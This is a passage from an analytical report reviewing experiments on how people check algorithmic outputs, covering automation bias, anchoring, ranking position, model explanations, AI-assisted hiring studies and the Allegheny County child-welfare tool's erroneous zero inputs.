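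The AI reduced the typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), someone who had been correct alone moved to the wrong side along with the AI. In 29, a correct AI estimate moved someone from the wrong side to the correct one. Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes were no more frequent with the countdown, but the final estimates in those cases were further from the truth (28 points off on average, against 19 without it).

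The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong from the start, so the rate among cases where harm was possible must be higher. But estimating cell percentages by eye is difficult, and some pathologists would have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt anyway. No group repeated the task without the AI, so how many is unknown.

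Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, within seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The main analysis covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture showed enough to classify the aircraft. When the advice was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it in an estimated 8.3% of cases, and members of the public in 18.2%.

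Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but the groups also differed in skill. The public sample got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time people had become far more familiar with AI.

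The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because the number of trials behind it is about what one would expect if it included trials in which people already agreed with the advice and so had no answer to change.

### Knowing which outputs to doubt

A reviewer who can't check everything needs some idea which outputs are likely to be wrong. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020), online workers read short profiles of criminal defendants or loan applicants and predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, or whether an applicant would fail to repay. Some also saw a risk score. The workers had a financial incentive to give honest predictions, but no record in which they could check the answer.

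The score made predictions more accurate in almost every version of the experiment. However, in all but one case, people did not rely on it more when it performed well than when it performed badly. They could not consistently judge the quality of the score's predictions or their own. When the score suggested a higher risk than people would otherwise have predicted, it influenced predictions about black defendants 25.9% more than those about white defendants.

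Sele and Chugunova reached a more pessimistic result in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), an online experiment with 292 people. Participants who could adjust an algorithm's predictions were less likely to do so when the predictions were least accurate. As in Green and Chen's work, participants had to forecast an outcome they could not look up.

The recruiter first has to judge whether Ruiz's score might be wrong. Her CV would settle the question, but the recruiter needs a reason to open it. If people generally can't tell which scores are bad, they will often spend their time checking the wrong files.

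A pooled estimate from medicine is that wrong advice from a decision support system makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. Rosbach and colleagues credit this finding to Lyell and Coiera, but it probably comes from an earlier review by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012). The increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone got 20% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise this to about 25%. The effect was much larger in the first capsule experiment, where one student in 14 misdiagnosed the fault without an aid and 43% followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. The difference may be partly because clinicians already make many mistakes on hard cases, which leaves less room for bad advice to add more.

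### How closely the experiments match real reviewing

The results vary widely, and so do the tasks and the frequency of errors.

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they could check | Share of outputs that were wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 40 students with an aid | Gauges and map on the same screen | 12 of 100 | Followed 65% of wrong instructions and missed 41% of unannounced events |
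| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 students with an aid | Readings one click away | 1 of 19 | 43% followed the wrong diagnosis |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 students | Readings one click away | From 1 of 21 to 2 of 7 | 12.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | The tissue image | About half | 7% of all estimates went from right to wrong |
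| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | The picture of the aircraft | About half | 8% and 18% switched to the wrong answer |
| Edakoth and colleagues | 801 volunteers | Both photographs | 9 of 12 pairs | Accepted 8.5% to 21% of false matches |

Most participants were students or volunteers with little to lose. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. The pathologists were looking at archive images, so no patient was waiting for a result. People might check more carefully when a mistake would hurt someone, although the recruiter in the earlier example may lose very little by wrongly rejecting Ruiz.

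Manzey and colleagues point out that habits which take months or years to form at work have only a few hours to develop in a laboratory experiment. Their students had also just practised checking diagnoses. Both facts suggest that real reviewers check less than the students did.

The errors were also unusually common. If 2% of records contain an error, a recruiter who opens 50 files will see one on average. Errors were more frequent than that in every experiment in the table, and in three of them at least half of the outputs were wrong. If people do get worse at finding errors when errors are rare, these detection rates are too high for an office with a good parser.

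Perhaps the biggest difference is that in the flight, capsule and aircraft experiments, the underlying readings were correct and the aid drew the wrong conclusion from them, which in a scoring system would be a model error. The aid's conclusion was also specific enough to check directly, since an instruction to reset the gauges is plainly wrong if the gauges are normal. Ruiz's CV shows that the zero in the experience field is wrong, but nobody can tell from a CV whether 47 is the right score. To find the error, the recruiter has to suspect the score, find out which inputs went into it, and compare each of them with the CV.

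*Bias in the Loop* is the exception, because its planted errors were wrong extracted values. But its participants saw each value directly, next to the table it supposedly came from, and their only task was to compare the two. In an experiment that matched Ruiz's case, reviewers would see a score computed from a misread CV, could open the CV with one click, and would be asked to name the wrong field if they doubted the score.

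## Experiments on showing numbers, ranks and explanations

The aids in most of those experiments gave an instruction or a diagnosis. Scoring software instead shows a recruiter a number, a position in a list and sometimes an explanation, and this format might make people less likely to check. Most of the evidence comes from outside hiring, and many of the experiments recorded what people chose but not what they looked at.

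### Numbers beside words

People give extra weight to information shown as numbers. *Does counting change what counts* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on this with more than 23,000 people. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between two candidates for a summer internship, one with a better calculus grade and the other with a better management grade. Half saw the management grades as percentages and the calculus grades as letters, and the other half saw the reverse. The candidate with the better management grade was chosen by 83.8% of people when the management grades were percentages and by 68.9% when they were letters.

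The effect persisted when money was at stake. Another 1,000 people each hired one of two real online workers and earned five cents for every trivia question the worker had answered correctly. They saw how both workers had scored in a maths game and an angles game, with one game's scores shown as numbers and the other's as partly filled bars. They chose the worker with the better maths score 66.5% of the time when maths scores were numbers and 54.5% of the time when they were bars. Maths scores predicted trivia results better than angles scores did, so people who saw maths scores as bars earned about 6% less.

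Chang and colleagues also compared mixed formats with uniform ones. They asked 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. People chose the engineer more likely to advance 27.9% of the time when both likelihoods were given as numbers and 32.7% of the time when both were in words, not a significant difference. They chose that engineer 44.2% of the time when only the likelihood of advancing was a number, and 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was. The instructions gave the number for each verbal label ("likely" meant 70%), so vague wording can't explain the result.

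The likely reason is that numbers are easy to compare. In an experiment about funding a park, scores such as 75/100 shifted choices by about nine percentage points towards the project that did better on the numerical measure. When the same scores appeared as awkward fractions such as 51/68, the effect disappeared and reversed slightly. The effect was larger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but actual mathematical ability made no clear difference.

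A recruiter comparing Ruiz with the applicant in 20th place sees scores of 47 and 74, and two CVs in words. The scores are much easier to compare, so the recruiter will probably give them more weight than the same information in words. Splitting the score into several numbers, as some dashboards do, would still leave the CV in words.

These experiments didn't test whether numbers stop people from reading. Someone could read every word on the screen and still give more weight to the number. Also, both the numbers and the words were correct, whereas Ruiz's CV contradicts her score.

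### Scores as anchors

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. In one of their experiments, people spun a rigged wheel and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The typical answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number and adjust too little.

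Expertise offers limited protection against the influence of a number shown beforehand. In a 1987 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents read a booklet that gave either a high or a low asking price for a house, then visit the house and value it. The agents' valuations moved 41% as far as the asking price did, compared with 48% for business students.

Risk scores can also anchor people's judgments. Two experiments used COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to predict reoffending. Online workers read short profiles of 40 real defendants, rated each one's risk, and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. In the first experiment, predictions were correct 54.2% of the time among 75 people who saw only the profiles, 51.0% among 75 who also saw the COMPAS scores, and 53.5% among 75 who saw the scores and a warning about possible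 racial bias. Neither the scores nor the warning significantly changed accuracy.

The second experiment raised or lowered each score by three points, within the limits of the ten-point scale. People who saw the lowered scores rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, while those who saw the raised scores rated the same defendants at 5.96. The experimenters calculated that people's ratings moved 57% as far as the displayed scores. If anchoring were equally strong in hiring, an error that lowered Ruiz's score by 40 points would lower the recruiter's own rating of her by about 23 points, even if the recruiter had read her CV.

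The two results are hard to reconcile. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, so people who relied this heavily on its scores should have made better predictions than people who never saw them. People gave their ratings and yes/no predictions in answer to separate questions, so perhaps the scores changed many ratings without changing the predictions.

Some of the 57% may also be sensible, because the workers, unlike Ruiz's recruiter, had no record to check the answer against. Still, the experiment resembles her case in that the score changed while the facts in front of the reader stayed the same.

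### Position in a ranked list

The first item in a list usually gets the most attention, but it is often also the best item. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, researchers reorder a list without changing its items. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that did this with Google results while tracking students' eye movements. When the results were in their normal order, students looked at the first two almost equally often but clicked the first far more.

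In the next phase, some students unknowingly received lists with the top two results swapped, and others received the whole list in reverse. Separate judges decided which results looked more relevant to the question. The table combines the normal and swapped lists and counts cases where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| More relevant result, according to the judges | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Share choosing the first |
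|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 | 94% |
| Neither | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| The second | 15 | 9 | 63% |

If position had no influence, the share in the middle row should be close to 50%. Quality also mattered, because the share fell from 94% to 63% when the better result was in second place. The percentages are rough because they come from fewer than 22 students, who each contributed several clicks. *In Google we trust*, a later paper by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (largely the same team), also found that students favoured higher links even when these were less relevant.

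In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when it was shown first, 55% when it was shown second and 50% when it was shown last. Position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance had far more influence on what they clicked. Most of the students were studying library science or a similar subject, so they may have been unusually careful searchers.

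Other experiments suggest that position mainly affects what people look at. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), the odds that someone would click an accurate result fell by about 16% with each place down the list, but people rated results as equally trustworthy wherever they appeared. If the fall is constant, the tenth result has about a fifth of the first one's odds (0.84⁹ ≈ 0.21). *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* found that people were less likely to find the right answer when it was low on the page, partly because they rarely looked there. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) found that when a digital library shuffled its recommendations at random, higher places still got more clicks, but the most relevant item got 29% more clicks on average wherever it appeared.

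This is fairly good news for a strong applicant whom the software ranks 15th instead of sixth, because a recruiter who opens the file will probably recognise its quality. It does not help Ruiz, who is ranked 118th. A recruiter who has to read the top 20 will reach the 20th, whereas someone using a search engine can stop at the first good answer. Position therefore probably matters less within the top 20 than it does in web searches, and the drop at the cut-off is much steeper.

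People look further down a list when the top results seem poor. The German students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a reversed page of results, compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal one. But the error in Ruiz's record doesn't make the top of the list look poor, so the recruiter has no reason to scroll down.

This reaction also makes position effects harder to measure. Thumbtack, a website where customers look for local tradespeople and other professionals, swapped pairs of search results to measure how much position affected its results. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) explains that a fully random order would have given customers worse matches and might have led them to stop trusting the ranking, which could change the effect under study.

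In the eye-tracking study in *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking* (2021), an item that stood out drew attention away from the top of the list. A warning symbol beside an applicant's name might have a similar effect, but only within the part of the list visible on the recruiter's screen.

### Showing how the model works

An explanation could help a reviewer to notice a bad score, but it also gives them more to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The simplest version of the model used two facts:

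price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw a "clear" model, which displayed these weights and the calculation. Others saw a "black box", which displayed only the predicted price. Some versions of the model used eight facts instead of two. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment, so even those with the black box could see the data the model used.

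To test whether people could spot a bad prediction, the researchers included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its formula gives $1,516,000 for this apartment, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. The model's price was therefore too high, and a careful participant should have given a much lower estimate.

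In the first two experiments, people with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box. The second experiment divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones, but this made little difference. For another unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with either kind of model estimated the price less accurately than people with no model. On ordinary apartments the model helped, although people would have done better still by copying its predictions.

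In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message that pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, the clear model again made people worse at correcting the price. The message led people to depart further from the model's price, and among those who saw it there was no significant difference between the clear model and the black box.

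Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. They also considered anchoring, because participants in the first two experiments had to guess what the model would predict. Those with a clear model could guess its inflated price more accurately, which may have given them a higher anchor. The fourth experiment left out this step and the clear model still did harm, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.

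Overload is plausible, but the message doesn't prove it. Seeing the calculation might instead make a wrong price seem justified, since anyone can check that three bathrooms at $350,000 each add up to $1,050,000. A message telling people to think about the layout would help in either case.

The clear model is much like the points table that gave Ruiz 47. The experiments compared showing the weights with hiding them, and the data stayed visible either way, so they don't show that employers should hide the whole breakdown. Ruiz's recruiter needed to see the recorded zero, even if the points per year of experience were hidden.

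### Explanations that make checking easier

Some explanations make people less likely to accept wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, after seeing a suggestion from an AI that was wrong 20% of the time. In some versions, the screen also highlighted the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

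The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. Checking whether a line crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze that large. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same route but were tedious to follow, and people who received them accepted as many wrong answers as people with no explanation.

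When the mistake was made even more obvious, by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, with 114 people, raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Both results fit the cost-of-checking inequality.

The maze and apartment results can both be right, because the explanations let people check different things. The highlighted route let people compare the AI's answer with the walls of the maze, which were correct and on the same screen. The clear apartment model let them check its arithmetic, which was also correct. But the model wrongly assumed that every bathroom adds the same amount, and nothing on the screen contradicted that. Participants had to notice the error from their own knowledge of apartments, while reading more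 numbers than the black-box group.

If this is the right way to reconcile them, an explanation will help people catch an input error when it puts the software's data next to the source record. A screen that shows "0 years" beside the employment section of Ruiz's CV would work more like the highlighted route than a breakdown of her score by criterion, which doesn't show the two together.

### Wrong predictions from correct inputs

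None of these experiments tested whether people could find a wrong input. The table shows what was wrong in each.

| Experiments | What was wrong | How people could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Nothing | Not applicable |
| COMPAS, second experiment | Scores up to three points too high or too low | By making their own forecast |
| Joachims and colleagues; Schultheiß and colleagues | The order of the search results | By reading the results |
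| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Predicted prices of unusual apartments | By using their own knowledge of apartments |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | One in five suggested exits | By solving the maze or following the route |

The apartment experiments came closest to testing a data error, perhaps by accident. For the fourth experiment, the researchers invented several details and presented them as true. The strangest apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. In a real database, "three bathrooms" would probably be a typing error. Changing it to one bathroom would lower the model's price from $1,140,000 to $440,000.

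A participant who suspected such an error would have given a lower price, and so would one who thought the model overvalued bathrooms. The researchers asked participants to give a price and say how confident they were, so the data can't show whether a participant doubted the record or the model.

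## Experiments with people making hiring decisions

Several studies have looked at how people choose between job candidates when software recommends some of them. In most, the researchers distorted the recommendations but left the candidates' data unchanged. Those studies therefore tested whether people resist bad advice, but not whether they notice when the software has misread a CV.

### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

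In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 online participants in the United States, who picked people to interview for jobs such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth had a work history written for a different job. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated race. ChatGPT wrote the work histories. For each job, the researchers used the four that other people had rated most similar in quality.

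The researchers also made up the recommendations, which participants believed came from an AI. Each participant first chose candidates without recommendations. The next three rounds, in random order, had neutral recommendations (one white and one non-white candidate), moderately biased ones and severely biased ones. The moderate bias either matched that of three real language models, which favoured white candidates about three quarters of the time, or reversed it. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

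The table shows the estimated share of choices in which two of the three picks were white.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

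When the AI was severely biased, people favoured the same group as the AI in about 90% of choices for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. When it was moderately biased, their choices closely matched the AI's rates, with no significant differences.

Wilson and colleagues dropped the 15% of trials in which someone picked the unqualified fifth candidate. In the rest, people picked three of the four qualified candidates, so their choices differed only in which one they left out. The four were about equally good, so using the AI to break the tie didn't make their choices worse, and no CV gave them evidence that it was wrong. The result is still serious for discrimination, because many tie-breaks in the same direction add up. But it doesn't mean that 90% of recruiters would reject someone whose CV showed that the AI was wrong.

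The fifth candidate is a closer test of that. His CV didn't fit the job, as might happen if software attached someone else's work history to his name. Participants picked him less often than the 60% expected from random choice, so most of them evidently read the CVs. But the AI never recommended him, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have picked him if it had.

Taking an implicit association test first may have reduced the bias. The test times how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status. Participants who began with it made choices that were less stereotyped by about 13 percentage points. An article from the University of Washington reports this as a 13% drop in bias, but none of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant. The test seems to have changed which candidates people favoured for which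 jobs, but it had no clear effect on how closely they followed the AI.

### Why a more accurate tool could weaken review

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths ability, and the recruiters had to decide which applicants were above a certain level. They earned their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

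One group of recruiters worked without recommendations. The others received recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and the instructions told them which rate applied. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the recruiters judged 32 without feedback. The table gives estimates for those 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

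| Recommendations | Followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Nearly always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. They also made slightly more correct decisions, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, their lead was of borderline statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time spent but not for accuracy.

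The recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, and they rejected a quarter of its recommendations, so they weren't obviously inattentive. It would be more accurate to say that the worse tool slowed people down. All the groups opened about the same number of sections per application, so recruiters with the worse tool probably spent the extra time reading them. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis in the capsule experiment also spent longer on each reading.

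Together, the figures in the table imply that recruiters rejected about half of the 85% tool's wrong recommendations and about 95% of the 75% tool's. Recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the 95% figure is hard to believe, and at least one of the estimates behind it is probably wrong.

Dell'Acqua also built a model of why a better tool might lead to worse decisions. The tool gives the recruiter a probability P that the candidate is good. The recruiter can decide on that basis or find out for certain at a cost C. If a correct decision is worth 1, deciding without a check is worth P or 1 − P, whichever is larger, and checking is worth 1 − C. The recruiter therefore checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

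A more accurate tool produces more probabilities near 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates. Suppose half of all candidates are good and C is 0.1. The model then gives these results:

| Accuracy of the tool alone | Candidates checked | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Moving from the 75% tool to the 85% tool raises the number of wrong decisions by more than half. The recruiter is still better off because they value the saved effort more than the lost accuracy, but the employer or the candidate may not. Here a better tool can increase the number of errors in the finished work, whereas in Lijo's model, described earlier, it left that number unchanged.

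The result depends on the assumption that a check always reveals the truth, but the recruiters' own judgment was much less reliable. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate tool were right only about 74% of the time, when they could have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation. Collins would remove recruiters from simple predictions like this. Even recruiters who knew that their tool was almost always right overruled it 15% of the time. Managers who overrule job tests raise similar questions.

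Collins also doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that its tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its tool had performed "well" and made "some". Practice would have done little to help recruiters tell the tools apart, because in the eight practice rounds with a recommendation they would have seen about one mistake from the better tool or two from the worse.

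The case for removing the recruiters is convincing for predictions but weaker for input errors. Nobody can reliably judge maths ability from a CV, but a recruiter who compares Ruiz's stored experience with her CV will nearly always get the right answer. The model's assumption is realistic for that kind of check, so a better parser could well lead recruiters to miss a larger share of the remaining errors. A worse parser still wouldn't be the better choice, because it would give recruiters many more errors to find.

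### Correcting scores without noticing the bias

In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 people, mostly without experience in human resources, to help choose a manager and a software developer. For each job, participants saw eight applicants, each with a photo, a short career summary and a score out of 100 that participants could change with a slider. For half of the participants, applicants with Turkish names had scores about ten points lower than equally qualified applicants with German names, and never reached the final selection.

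People who saw the biased scores changed them more, although the effect was small. On average, participants raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered the Germans'. When they were then asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, 54 of the 130 who had seen biased scores said yes, as did 15 of the 130 who had seen fair ones. Some of the 54 may therefore have been guessing or responding to the question itself.

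Participants who changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some participants adjusted individual scores to match qualifications without seeing the pattern, though others may have seen it and not thought of it as bias. Either way, this is good evidence that people can correct scores without identifying the cause of the errors.

People who were unhappy with the final selection reported the bias more often. To complain, they had to choose a reason, such as the applicants' age, qualifications or diversity. Having to give a reason may have made them think about the cause, but people who had already noticed the bias would also have been more likely to complain.

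### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well or repaid more.

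About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The instructions explained this difference, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

The professionals relied very little on either AI. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the grade. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, although this result may overstate the AI's advantage because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

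The generic AI, which was discriminatory, still had an effect. Professionals without an AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Professionals followed the two AIs equally often, despite knowing that one of them could lead them to discriminate. Recommendations can therefore change who gets hired across many decisions even if the people making those decisions seldom follow them.

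It is not clear why this experiment found so much less reliance than the one by Wilson and colleagues. The professionals had money at stake, and their applicants differed more, so there were fewer ties to break. They had also stated what they valued in an applicant before seeing any recommendations, which may have given them a view to defend. The apartment experiments give some support to this last explanation, because the harm from the clear model disappeared when people made their own estimate first.

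### Recruiters in their ordinary work

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied how recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, filled 58,765 vacancies. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. The recruiter could look at this list first or skip it and search by hand. The search results hid names, photos and gender.

The researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, a measure closely related to the impact ratio. This ratio averaged 0.70 for the software's top recommendations, 0.81 for people contacted by recruiters who skipped the list, and 0.85 for people contacted by recruiters who looked at it.

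Within that last group, candidates whom recruiters contacted from the list averaged 0.79, and those they found in later searches averaged 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the recommendations first led to fairer searches afterwards. They may be right, but recruiters chose when to look, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. The comparison between the software's list and the people recruiters contacted from it is more convincing because it covers the same vacancies. In that comparison, the recruiters' choices were clearly more balanced than the list.

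The study also gives a rare count of how many records recruiters open. For an average vacancy, they saw summaries of 106 candidates, opened 24 CVs and contacted 23 people. They could contact someone without opening the CV, but even if the two groups didn't overlap, they passed over more than half of the candidates on the summary alone. If a summary left out a candidate's last job, the recruiter would usually not have found out.

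### What recruiters say about their own control

Thirteen of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also took part in interviews and workshops. They thought they could judge case by case when to rely on an AI, but they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. They also complained that they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out well. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) also looks at recruiters' sense of control when they use generative AI.

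Interviews like these are useful for learning what recruiters worry about and what their employers expect, but they are poor evidence of how much an AI influences anyone. In the experiment, professionals with an AI earned no more than those without one, so their case-by-case judgment gave them no advantage.

Wilson and colleagues found that the recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. When the recommendations severely favoured non-white candidates, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to select mostly white candidates for high-status jobs. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research that similarly found experienced recruiters might accept an AI's inconsistent recommendations despite having expressed scepticism about such tools.

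Self-reports are even less informative about input errors, because recruiters can't describe the errors they missed. A recruiter who had never opened Ruiz's CV could honestly say that they always overrule the software when it is wrong.

### From biased advice to wrong data

None of these researchers put a false fact into a candidate's record and then measured who found it. Wilson and colleagues removed the employment dates from the CVs because people had used the dates to judge quality, so an error like Ruiz's could not have appeared.

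Recommendations probably also influence recruiters when the error is in the data, because a recruiter who sees a score of 47 can't tell whether it reflects a biased model or a lost work history, and has no reason to treat the two differently. The effect may differ in size, though. Ruiz's CV contradicts her score, so a recruiter who reads it should be harder to sway than someone choosing among four equally good candidates. A recruiter who reads only a summary based on the parser's data wouldn't see that contradiction.

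The rates at which people noticed bias don't apply to input errors, because people detect the two in different ways. To notice that an algorithm favours Germans, someone has to compare several applicants. Ruiz's error is visible in a single application, but only to someone who compares the stored data with the CV. For the same reason, training people to recognise stereotypes would not help them find a missing date, though warning them about the software's particular faults might. Kupfer and colleagues have tested such warnings in a preselection task.

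Extra effort may not help recruiters catch data errors either. The recruiters who slowed down in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent the time on the same stored facts that the tool was meant to interpret. If one of those facts had been wrong, they might still have believed it after reading it for longer, because the screen showed no original document to compare it with.

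## Field studies of experts who were shown wrong or varying scores

It would be unethical to give child protection staff false scores to test whether they notice, so field evidence on wrong scores comes mostly from accidents. One of the best documented happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose child welfare screening tool appeared earlier in this report as an example of false zeros.

### The zeros in Allegheny County

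When someone phones Allegheny County to report possible child neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor approves or changes the recommendation. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version used more than 100 facts about each child, from sources that included jail bookings and public mental health services. It predicted whether a judge would place the child in care within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again if it didn't. If a case involved several children, the screener saw only the highest score.

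A placement score of 18 or more also added a "mandatory" label, but this was a default, since a screener could still close the case with a supervisor's approval. Staff followed the label 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

When the tool ran, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, like the zero in Ruiz's experience field. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Other differences arose because facts such as the identity of the alleged perpetrator can change as a case develops. The table uses counts from their 2022 follow-up, which covered 10,946 cases after the launch.

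| Displayed score | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the recalculated score | 5,836 | 53% |
| Same as the recalculated score | 2,458 | 22% |
| Higher than the recalculated score | 2,652 | 24% |

Most of the errors were small, but they had a large effect on the labels. Of the 2,849 cases that should have had a mandatory label, 1,958 (69%) did not. Only 41 cases had the label by mistake.

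The first paper covered 11,802 cases between August 2016 and December 2017. The county investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory, but 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, it investigated almost 60% of those whose score understated the risk and about 30% of the others. Among the cases it investigated in this range, it offered services in more than half of those with understated risk and in 15% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that screeners were able to override many of the wrong scores.

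### Overriding a score without suspecting the data

These figures don't show that anybody noticed a wrong input. Suppose a boy's record wrongly shows zero earlier reports, which lowers his score from 17 to 12. A screener who finds the call worrying may recommend an investigation without suspecting that the score is wrong. Similarly, the recruiter who knew the bus company could interview Ruiz without finding her false zero.

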